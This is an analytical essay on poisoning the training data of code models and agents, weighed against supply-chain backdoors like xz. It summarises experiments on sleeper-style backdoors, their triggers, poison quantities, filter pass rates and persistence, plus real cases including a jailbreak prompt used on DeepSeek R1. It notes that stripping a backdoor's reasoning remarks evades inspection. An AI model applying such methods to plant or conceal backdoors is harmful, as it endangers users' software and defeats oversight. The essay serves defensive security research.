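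A poisoner's main weakness is having to repeat the attack across files. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, 157 of the 174 packages belonged to groups that shared malicious code or depended on one another, so one discovery could expose several packages. A PyPI package called jeilyfish, which fetched a script for stealing encryption keys, had been available for almost a year when a second package appeared that depended on it. Someone reported both 13 days later. Someone who suspected one poisoned file could likewise search public code for similar ones. The attacker could vary the files to prevent this, but they would all still have to teach the model the same behavior.

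The attack might also come to light when somebody exploits it, as the Magento backdoor did, but tracing it to its source would take many more steps. The weakness investigators found in the victim's program would look like a programmer's mistake. Somebody would have to learn that a model wrote the code, notice that the model makes the same mistake elsewhere under similar conditions, and then search its training data for the cause. For most models, only the developer's own staff could do that search.

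Teaching a model to recommend a malicious package gives the attacker more control, but it makes the attack much easier to trace and about as easy to discover as ordinary malware. The package has to run on the victim's machine to do any harm, and there it can slow things down, crash or send suspicious traffic. Once somebody reports it, the registry can remove it, and the model then recommends a package that is no longer available there.

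### Cleaning up afterwards

Malicious packages can stay available after they are discovered. Three of the eight MALFEX packages were still on npm on 7 October 2026, a week after Ahmed's article. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that some of the eight also lacked security advisories, so a tool that relies on advisories would not have warned anyone about them. Packages deleted from a registry can also remain on its mirrors, which are copies run by other organisations. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the main PyPI mirrors.

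Even the xz backdoor is still available in some Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of a system and its programs. People often build new images on top of old ones and share them on Docker Hub, a public site. In August 2025, more than 16 months after Freund exposed the backdoor, the security company Binarly found it in 12 Debian images there. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) also lists 24 images that other people had built on those 12. Four of the 24 were the latest version their project offered.

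There are probably more such images. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and no index of which images are built on which, so Binarly listed likely candidates by hand. It searched only for Debian images and images built directly on them, and didn't check for further images built on those.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images, but Debian left them up. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* reports that Debian did so because the images are out of date and nobody should be using them. Somebody had built on them, however. Binarly partly agreed with Debian and accepted that the danger is limited, because an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a machine running the login service from one of these images.

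This sort of cleanup is well defined, though it has gaps. The backdoor alters a library in a recognisable way, so Binarly could write a scanner that finds it with hardly any false alarms. Anyone with an infected image can remove the backdoor by rebuilding the image with a clean version of xz.

A poisoned model has no infected component to replace. Its developer could retrain it without the poisoned files, starting from a point before they were used, but would have to identify those files and pay for the training. Further training might weaken the unwanted behaviour more cheaply, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test whether it has worked.

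Models already suggest some packages that registries have removed, though the example is a mild one. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for people to follow the advice, a trick known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the names that recent models suggest and found at least 23 that had belonged to packages the registries removed for containing malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with placeholders, and ten were on PyPI, where the packages no longer exist.

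This shows that removing a package from a registry doesn't stop models from recommending it, but it isn't evidence of poisoning. The models may have learned the names from the malicious packages or from articles warning about them. They may also have produced the names by mistake, since a typosquat is designed to be a name that somebody might produce that way.

Poisoning could spread through copies, much as the Docker images did. Developers often start from somebody else's open-weight model and train it further, so a backdoor in the original might be passed on to models whose makers never saw the poisoned data. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. But a company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once.

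The company would then have to keep the next model from learning the same thing. Datasets are also copies, so if a maintainer repairs a file today, the old version stays in The Stack v3 until Hugging Face removes it. Developers who have already downloaded the dataset would also have to delete the old version from their copies.

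## What planted code does to a model: the experimental evidence

In most laboratory experiments on poisoning, researchers put the poisoned text into the training set themselves, and in some they also trained the model. So for each experiment it matters whether a real attacker would only need to poison public data or would need access to a later stage of training.

### Early attacks on code completion

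The early experiments used small models that suggested a programmer's next few words or lines. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues got two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, to recommend weak encryption settings. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) says this backdoor lacked stealth because it activated whenever a programmer used an encryption library.

Two later attacks made the poisoned files harder to spot. Both targeted CodeGen, Salesforce's family of open code models, during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani and colleagues hid the vulnerable code in docstrings, explanatory text that doesn't run as code. In *CodeBreaker* (2024), Yan and colleagues used a large language model to disguise the vulnerable code so that scanning tools missed it.

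All three attacks could work through public code alone if a developer collected it. But none of the poisoned models then went through the post-training that current assistants get, so these papers couldn't show whether the poisoning would survive it.

### What 250 documents did

The best-known result comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, but 100 were not.

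The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. That is somewhat more than the 287,000 tokens in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation.

The planted behaviour was very simple, though, as the model only had to write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training. They did not test vulnerable code or the actions of an agent, and they say they have not shown that a backdoor can survive realistic post-training. A model has to learn much more to write a working program with one well-placed flaw than to write gibberish, and that may take many more documents.

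In principle, this attack needs only public data. The experiment started with the poisoned documents already in the dataset, so it did not test the crawler or the filters.

### An agent that runs a stranger's script

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous attack, again assuming an attacker with access only to public data. They planted documents in 100 billion tokens of web text and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent would write a command to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time, which partly answers the sceptics' objection that nobody can adjust a poisoning attack after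 the data has been planted.

One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's computers. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. An agent that succeeded on only 8% of tries would score about as well. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a real agent would meet the trigger many times, which is fair if nobody notices the early failures or successes.

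The other trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. With this trigger the figure was 10.5%. On the same tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of samples. At that upper limit, a developer who ran 10,000 tasks without the trigger would see the command about six times and would find it hard to dismiss.

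The amount of poison is a bigger problem for the attacker. By the paper's ratio, 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the agent wrote the command for 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and the rate was 0.8% in a run with 20 times as much poison, so neither number is precise.

Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they couldn't tell whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. For a model like GLM-5, whose base training used 28.5 trillion tokens, an attacker could need anywhere from 500,000 to about 140 million documents.

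Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. They left open whether a poisoner could teach a coding agent to add subtle vulnerabilities suited to each program it edits, which is the attack that people worried about code models describe most often.

### Attacks that need a later stage of training

Attackers who can tamper with later training have an easier job. In *Poison with Style*, published in May 2026, the attacker fine-tunes an open code model and then offers it to the public as a secure one. The trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's existing code, so the attacker doesn't need to get a strange word into the prompt. Tran and colleagues tested the attack on three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When the existing code was in the chosen style, the 32-billion-parameter model produced one type of flaw, a failure to check inputs properly, in 95% of cases. Its scores on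 two standard coding tests fell by less than 6%.

Public data alone would not be enough for this attack. Tran and colleagues found that fine-tuning on real vulnerable code from open-source projects didn't work because the code was too low in quality and too varied. They had to generate their own, and the training set for the input-checking flaw held 19,846 samples. An outsider could also publish generated code, but couldn't control how a developer trained on it.

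Microsoft has studied similar attacks on coding agents. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned published models could lead an agent to run malicious code. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (November 2026) measured an attack in *Kerkoporta* in which the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it. This attack also requires control of a later training stage.

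Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to have one of three hidden behaviours: deleting the user's files, leaking the commands the user typed, or opening the computer to the attacker. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attack succeeded in 84–95% of trials on projects that the models had not seen in training. With half as much poison, it succeeded in 33–63%. So even with full control of fine-tuning, the attacker needed poison to make up a large part of the dataset.

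These models write out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned examples taught them to mention the trigger and the attacker's command there. When Syros and colleagues removed those remarks from the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Someone reading a poisoned model's reasoning could therefore detect the attack, although Syros and colleagues suggest that larger models might learn the backdoor without the remarks.

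*Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that less poison was enough to compromise agents that use websites and other tools. With 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack succeeded 97.13% of the time. The attacker needs access to that data, but the paper also considers an attacker who tampers only with the environment in which a developer records the examples. Such an attacker would be much more like Jia Tan than like someone uploading files to GitHub.

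### What survives later training

Experiments on persistence go back at least to Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones. The main results since then point in different directions:

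| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, leaking prompts, biased comparisons, ignoring safety training | Fine-tuning and preference training | The first three lasted |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Switching from English to German | Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers | Success fell to almost 0% in one model and below 30% in another |
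| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Favouring one company over another | Fine-tuning on instructions | In the largest model, the bias fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a script | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Success went from 92.0% to 92.7% |
| Syros and colleagues | Leaking the user's commands | A short period of reinforcement learning | Success went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model |

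The results probably disagree partly because later training removes a behaviour more easily when it covers the situations where that behaviour appears. The German experiment trained the model to do the opposite of what the poison had taught it. A developer could do that only after guessing what sort of behaviour to look for. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the clean training taught the agent to use commands but never corrected what it had learned about the trigger.

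This doesn't explain why a bias in favour of one company faded after ordinary fine-tuning in one experiment and lasted in another. Model size doesn't reliably predict what lasts either. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, whereas in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* larger models kept less of the bias. The largest model had 4 billion parameters in Hu and colleagues' study and 1.3 billion in the other, so it would be rash to extend either trend to a leading model.

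Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. That work is weaker evidence about public poisoning than it sounds because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the researchers added the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

In Syros and colleagues' experiment, the attacker also carried out the short reinforcement learning, and nobody tried to remove the backdoor. The reinforcement learning was meant to repair the damage that the poisoned fine-tuning had done to the models' normal work, and it partly did. The smaller model even beat the original on one of two tests, though the original had not had the extra training.

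### Filters and replacement models

In most of these experiments, researchers inserted the poison by hand after the data had been filtered. The exception is *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which simulated planting comments on web pages and ran the pages through a public set of filters. It estimated how likely a page is to have a comment section, how likely a text extractor is to keep the comment, and how likely the page is to pass the filters.

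0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

On that estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into a dataset. But the attacker can skip pages without a comment section. The chance of success on the remaining pages is about 4%, so 250 comments would take around 6,300 attempts. At the same rate, inserting Hu and colleagues' 500,000 documents would take about 13 million attempts.

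These figures are for web comments and don't apply directly to code. Anyone can create a repository without having to find a page that accepts comments, but code filters also remove a lot. Much of what they remove is copies and broken files, so original, working files should survive filtering more often than average.

Filters that look for obvious attacks may not help much. In *Malice in Agentland*, four ready-made models for detecting unsafe content failed to screen out the poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues found that documents describing the planted behaviour in ordinary prose had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for imitation conversations. The prose documents would also be harder to filter out.

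Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the comment study, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. Rewriting code in the same way might correct an insecure setting or copy it, depending on the model used.

None of these experiments tested whether a backdoor carries over when a developer replaces the model. A replacement trained from scratch would have to learn the backdoor again from the data, which it might not do if the filters have changed. If the developer trains the old model further instead, whether the backdoor survives depends on what that training covers.

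### A backdoored library and a poisoned model compared

An attacker deciding between the two would care about much more than the chance of implanting something.

| Property | Backdoored library | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Can check exactly which program or machine it is on | Can respond to a trigger, but the target must use that model |
| Testing before use | On a copy of the target's software | On a substitute model, then on the real one after release |
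| Reliability | Nearly the same result every time, apart from bugs | Varies between tries and between users' tools |
| Lifetime | Until users replace it or another change disables it | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model |
| Deniability | Poor once somebody reads the code | Good for an ordinary-looking flaw, poor for a hidden command |
| Removal | Withdraw the release and install a clean one | Retrain or withdraw the model, and remove the poisoned data |

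A model can be trained to tamper with code from one project and leave other code alone. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes fine-tuning five open models to add a harmless marker whenever they edited Linux kernel code. All five added it in every one of 613 kernel tasks and in none of 328 others, including tasks from other operating systems. Mada works for Aisle, a company that sells security software, and controlled the models' weights. Even with no false triggers in 328 tasks, the true rate could be nearly 1%, which would be far too high for a backdoor that has to stay hidden across millions of users.

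Syros and colleagues restricted their backdoor to one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. With that harness, the backdoor worked in 62.8% of trials on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one, and it never worked with a different harness. This is about as precise as the event-stream attack, whose malicious code activated only inside Copay. But Syros and colleagues could choose each training example, including harmless ones that taught the model when not to act, while someone who plants files on GitHub can't control what other data the model is trained on.

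The formatting trigger in *Poison with Style* is much less selective. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the leading Python projects they examined enforced a code style. A trigger based on a popular style would therefore activate in a huge number of projects, giving the attacker many victims but also giving other people many chances to notice.

Testing an attack is harder for someone poisoning a model than it was for the event-stream attacker, who could test on a copy of Copay. A poisoner could train a small model on the same poison, but the results may not carry over to a larger one. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest, so a test on the smallest would have made a fairly strong attack look weak. The company bias faded more in larger models, so a test on a small one would have made that attack look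 more effective than it was at larger sizes.

A model poisoner has much less control over the conditions of use than an attacker who backdoors a library. Syros and colleagues ran the same poisoned 4-billion-parameter model in three harnesses, and the attack's success rate was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37.3% in Codex. Library backdoors aren't perfectly reliable either, but when the first backdoored release of xz caused errors, the attacker could fix the bug in a second release.

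Neither method guarantees that a backdoor will last. The xz backdoor lasted 33 days before Freund reported it, and the Magento backdoor lasted for years. A backdoor in a model might stay hidden for longer than either and still be useless to the attacker if the developer replaced the model before anyone at the target used it. A backdoor in published weights can last longer because nobody can recall the weights.

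Deniability is probably the poisoner's greatest advantage. The code hidden in xz was clearly deliberate, but a missing input check in a model's output looks like a common, honest mistake. The poisoner loses this advantage if the model runs a script from an unfamiliar website, and the strongest evidence so far for an attack through public pre-training data involves that kind of obvious behaviour.

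Ordinary tests are unlikely to set off a backdoor, but inspecting the weights may sometimes reveal one. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers put a backdoor into an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and found that leading AI agents could detect the unusual edits. Training on poisoned data may spread the change more widely, so the same search might not find it. Even after finding a backdoor in the weights, the developer still wouldn't know which of several hundred million files had put it there.

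### Would years of waiting pay?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker publishes a set of poisoned files large enough to change a model if most of them get into its training data. A crawler has a 0.8 chance of collecting the set, which then has a 0.5 chance of passing the filters. If it passes, there is a 0.5 chance that the planted behaviour survives training and a 0.2 chance that the finished model reaches a useful target.

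0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

So the attempt has a 4% chance of success. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.04)^10 ≈ 0.34

That 34% is probably too high because, as with single documents, sets that share a design may all pass the same filter or all fail it. If only the filter decision is shared, the chance of at least one success falls to about 28%. If the sets also go into the same model and all survive or disappear together, it falls to about 21%. If the sets succeed or fail together at all four steps, ten attempts are no better than one, and the chance is 4%.

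The attacker still averages 0.4 successes in every case. Shared steps make the successes cluster, which doesn't help an attacker who needs only one. The attacker could make the attempts more independent by using different designs and targeting different developers, but each attempt would take more work.

The 0.2 is the least certain number because no experiment has measured anything like it. Researchers supply the trigger themselves, so their results don't show how often a poisoned model would reach the right target. The chance could easily be 0.002, which would lower the whole estimate to 0.04%.

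At a 4% success rate, an attacker needs 25 attempts on average for each success. If every attempt took as long as the preparation for xz, that would be 58 years of work. If each took a month, it would be about 25 months, slightly less than the 847 days that the xz attacker spent. Poisoning could therefore be worth trying for someone who can make attempts quickly, but it would be a very poor use of two years if that were only enough time for one attempt.

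The public-data experiments give a poisoner no new reason to win a maintainer's trust. Spending a long time gaining trust makes more sense for someone trying to reach private post-training data, perhaps by working for a contractor. With the invented numbers, an insider who could skip collection and filtering would have a 10% chance of success instead of 4%. Infiltration would then be better only if it took less than two and a half times as long as an outside attempt. If an outside attempt takes a month, the insider would have about ten weeks to get hired and trusted with the data, which isn't long.

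That comparison may understate the insider's advantage, since an insider could also improve the chance that the behaviour survives, or implant something an outsider can't. In *Poison with Style*, an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning produced flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. If a poisoner can't get the same result from public files, years of infiltration might be worthwhile for a state that wants deniable flaws in other people's software. Hu and colleagues did not test that possibility.

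## Is anyone already poisoning training data?

At least one group is openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a protest project that drew attention in January 2026, asks website owners to serve faulty code to the crawlers that collect training data for AI companies. Three other cases are cited as possible examples, but the evidence for them is patchier. In each case, it matters whether someone meant to change a model, whether the material got into training data, and whether it changed a model's behavior.

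| Case | What somebody planted | Aimed at models? | In training data? | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny and DeepSeek R1 | Jailbreak prompts on GitHub | Unclear | Likely, but not shown | A jailbreak worked, perhaps for other reasons |
| Poison Fountain | Faulty code and text | Yes | In a public web archive, but not in any known training set | None measured |
| PolinRider | Malware in GitHub repositories | No, at developers | Possible by accident | None known |
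| Pravda network | Pro-Russian articles | Suspected | Unknown | Chatbots repeated some claims, probably after searching the web |

### Pliny and DeepSeek R1

On 29 January 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems, announced on X a real-world case of data poisoning. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) gave the details the following week in *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny writes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and keeps a GitHub repository of them for more than 25 models.

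The evidence is a single prompt given to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month. The prompt told R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models, then liberate itself and give an answer that clearly showed it had done so. According to Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, R1 then gave answers it would normally refuse to give. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so they concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from Pliny's repository during training.

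R1 had no internet connection, so it couldn't have looked Pliny up. Whatever it knew about Pliny came from its training, as is true of almost everyone a model has heard of. But R1 could have learned about Pliny from posts on X or articles about jailbreaking without ever seeing the repository.

R1 may not have needed even that much prior knowledge. The prompt describes the behavior it asks for, so a model that is good at following instructions could play a liberated AI much as it would play a pirate. R1 might also have complied with any similar prompt, regardless of whose name was in it.

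Some of these explanations would be easy to test. If the prompt worked just as well with an invented name in place of Pliny's, its success wouldn't depend on anything R1 had learned about Pliny. If R1 could complete an unusual passage from the repository when given the first half, it was almost certainly trained on the repository or a copy of it. Showing that those files caused the behaviour is harder, because it requires comparing R1 with a version trained without them, which only DeepSeek could easily do. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report none of these tests.

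Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator also make much of a prediction that the R1 case doesn't confirm. In late July 2024, Dominick Romano, who hosts weekly discussions about AI on X, said that planted data would take about six months to show up in new models, because companies retrain only at intervals. Figueroa announced the R1 case six months after that remark, but Romano meant the time between someone publishing a file and a model showing its effects. Figueroa and Pliny don't say when the relevant files went up or when DeepSeek collected them. Six months is still a reasonable guess at the delay.

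It isn't clear that Pliny meant to poison anything, either. The obvious reason to publish jailbreaks is so that people can use them. Pliny co-authored the report and could have said in it that the files were also meant for future models, but didn't.

R1 probably trained on some of Pliny's writing, since the repository was public and Pliny was well known. But that does not show that the repository taught R1 to drop its restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne cite this case as evidence that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening, but it is weak evidence.

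### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain wrote on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because such systems threaten the human species, according to a January 2026 Futurism article. A member of the project told The Register that regulation could no longer stop the technology and that only weapons were left. The same person said the members work for major American AI companies.

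Participating website owners set their servers to recognise AI crawlers and forward their requests to Poison Fountain. The service generates new code or text for each request, and the crawler receives it as if it were a page from the site. A company therefore can't avoid the material just by blocking Poison Fountain's address. It also can't search for known copies, since hardly any two responses are the same.

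The first replies were mostly about filtering. Futurism wondered whether AI companies would easily sift the material out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* pointed out that companies filter, clean and review their data long before it reaches a model. It suggested that specialist systems in hospitals or banks might be more exposed because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. In Reddit threads about Poison Fountain and similar tools, 11 users claimed that the output would get past the filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it.

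For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of them checked a sample by hand. Of the 164 pieces of code in the sample, 66.5% contained a defect, usually broken logic or the misuse of a real programming interface. Ordinary GitHub code also has bugs, so this figure would be easier to interpret alongside a hand-checked defect rate for that code.

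They then ran the code through a reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder 2, an openly documented code model. The filters passed 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of raw files from GitHub. They did almost nothing to remove the defects, and 65.2% of the surviving code in the hand-checked sample was still faulty. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code is grammatically valid, and these filters don't test whether a program works.

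Some filters removed much more of Poison Fountain's text. Three public pipelines for web text kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of it. But most of the rejected text failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. Real technical documentation failed the same rule more often, so this text was rejected for its format rather than its false statements.

A developer could ask a language model to look for the mistakes instead. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the checklist the human reviewers had used. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers agreed with one another at 0.92, while the models agreed with the reviewers at between 0.16 and 0.57. Running the code against automated tests should work better, because broken logic tends to fail a test. For the same reason, Poison Fountain's code is easier to catch than a deliberate security hole in a program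 that otherwise works.

So the sceptics on Reddit were wrong about the code, at least for public filters. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how well their private filters would work.

Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from Poison Fountain in the January to June 2026 crawls of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training datasets draw on. Ten were code, and all ten passed the StarCoder 2 filters. But StarCoder 2's developers took their source files from repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's code to GitHub for it to get into a dataset built this way. A tool called Slopinator uploads it automatically, though the tool came up only twice in more than 900,000 Reddit posts.

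All 14 documents came from the developer's own site. Zhang and colleagues also searched Common Crawl for one website that somebody else had connected to Poison Fountain, and found no record of it. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies don't publish what they fetch.

Nobody has found Poison Fountain's output in a released training dataset. The most useful comparison is Nepenthes, an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Zhang and colleagues looked for its pages in parts of FineWeb, a large public dataset built from Common Crawl, and found exactly one among more than 443 million documents. The crawl it came from had captured 34 pages of the maze, and their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters let through 3.0% of archived maze pages:

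34 × 0.03 ≈ 1

One page of nonsense about the Red Sox won't harm a model, but it shows that material made to interfere with AI crawlers can reach a training dataset without anyone's help, even when the filters work as designed. The same search could not have found Poison Fountain in FineWeb, because FineWeb's source crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

Even if a few hundred of Poison Fountain's documents got into a training set, they would probably do very little. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in laboratory models all linked the same trigger to the same behaviour. Poison Fountain's mistakes are all different, so they don't teach a model any particular behaviour, and each one competes with a huge amount of code that does the same thing correctly. To make a model worse at programming in general, the project would need to supply a noticeable share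 of the training data. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, so these effects are inferred rather than measured.

The project also looks small. In the first half of 2026, its developer wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit community, and only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues identified on Reddit involved data poisoning. But the service is easy to maintain. The developer released 11 new versions in about five months, and each took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything.

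Poison Fountain has very little in common with the xz attack. Its developer announced it, didn't need a maintainer's trust, and got material into a public archive within about half a year. Someone with the same tools and a narrower aim wouldn't announce the attack, and could have the service insert the same insecure coding pattern repeatedly instead of random mistakes.

### Malware in 7,600 repositories

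PolinRider is a North Korean hacking campaign that has put malicious code into thousands of GitHub repositories. *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) attributes it to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for the North Korean state. OpenSourceMalware had confirmed 675 infected repositories by 8 March 2026 and 4,367 by 9 July. In late November, The Hacker News put the total at more than 7,600 in an article whose headline said PolinRider "poisons" repositories.

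These attackers want to infect programmers' computers and steal from them, not to poison models. Many victims are job seekers who run a program a fake recruiter sent them as a test. The malware then uses the victim's own GitHub account to add malicious code to their projects, where it can infect the next person who downloads them. In July, individuals owned about 93% of the newly found repositories.

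A crawler that collects code for training does so regardless of why the code is there, so some of PolinRider's code could get into a dataset by accident. Whether it could have reached The Stack v3 depends partly on when the campaign began, because that dataset's crawl ended on 7 August 2025. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* dates PolinRider from December 2025, which would be too late. But The Hacker News reports evidence that it may have started in February 2025, about six months before the crawl ended.

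The dates in the repositories don't settle the matter. OpenSourceMalware reported that the attackers use a script that rewrites a project's history to make the tampering look like a normal commit. Some of the infected repositories date back to 2017, but they were legitimate projects that the attackers compromised much later. There would be no such doubt about a newer dataset, since thousands of infected repositories were public throughout 2026.

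The infected files are poor training material. In July, 94% of the infected repositories had the malicious code in a configuration file, such as those that tell a web project how to process its style sheets. Programmers copy these files from templates and hardly ever read them. The attackers add a block of scrambled JavaScript to them. Filters for very long lines or too few letters might well remove it. In most of the other repositories, the attackers hid the code in a fake font file, which a pipeline for source code would normally skip.

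Deduplication would remove many of the rest. Thousands of projects contain nearly the same configuration file, and The Stack v3 keeps the copy with the most stars, which will rarely be a job seeker's. But if the added code makes the infected files different enough to form their own group, one of them could be kept. An infection in a popular project is more worrying because its copy is more likely to have the most stars. Trend Micro found signs of infection in repositories belonging to the database company DataStax and to Neutralinojs.

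A newer version of the malware might get through more easily. The security company SafeDep found a loader, a small program that fetches and runs the rest of the malware, in 375 repositories. The loader is written in Python and sits in ordinary source files.

If some of this code did end up in a training set, a model could hurt someone only by reproducing it accurately enough for it to run, in a file where a user would leave it. Models mostly memorise passages they have seen many times, and deduplication is meant to remove the repeats. A scrambled block with a few wrong characters would not run. Accidental inclusion would therefore most likely have no effect, or produce an occasional line of gibberish at the end of a configuration file.

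PolinRider matters here mainly because its operators could use the same access to poison training data. They can edit thousands of repositories that belong to real people with real histories, and they stole that access instead of spending years earning trust. An attacker would need far fewer repositories to place 250 documents, and the documents would appear to come from unconnected developers. If the attackers added insecure but working code instead of malware, the searches that uncovered PolinRider would miss it, because they look for specific strings in the malicious code.

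There is no sign that they have poisoned training data. Like the other North Korean group that hijacked axios, they had a chance to try something slow and uncertain but chose quick theft, as the sceptics would expect.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. Few people read them, so some researchers suspect that the sites are meant for web crawlers and that Russia is trying to shape what chatbots say. If they are right, this would be the clearest case of a state seeding text for models.

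NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. When Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. They thought the chatbots used these sites mainly for obscure questions that reliable sources barely covered.

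The two studies' findings differ partly because their questions were different. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, and worded some of its prompts as a malicious user might. This is a fair way to test whether a chatbot can be made to repeat such claims, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would see them.

Neither result shows that the articles changed a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably just retrieved it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. No company retrains and releases a model in a day, so Gemini got the claim from a web search, despite Schneier's title.

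A Reddit group with 46,000 followers plants false stories for AI systems to find. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that the group once got the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

A researcher could check whether Pravda's claims have got into a model's weights by switching off web search and asking the questions again. A model that still repeated a claim from Pravda sites would have learned it in training, though possibly from Russian state media, whose material the network republishes.

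The network is also a poor guide to code. A propagandist benefits a little every time a chatbot repeats a slogan to anyone, while someone who plants a security flaw benefits only if it turns up in a program they can find and attack. But Pravda suggests that a state will pay to publish a lot of text with a very uncertain return if each article costs almost nothing. The alarming reading of xz assumes a state that would accept that uncertainty, but it doesn't require one that would put two years of skilled work into such an uncertain effort.

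### What the lack of a confirmed case shows

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker poisoning a code model that people were using. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such an attack would be to be detected and made public.

Let *p* be the probability, before looking at the record, that somebody has succeeded, and *d* the probability that a success would by now have become public and been confirmed. If no case is known, the probability that somebody has succeeded anyway is

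p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

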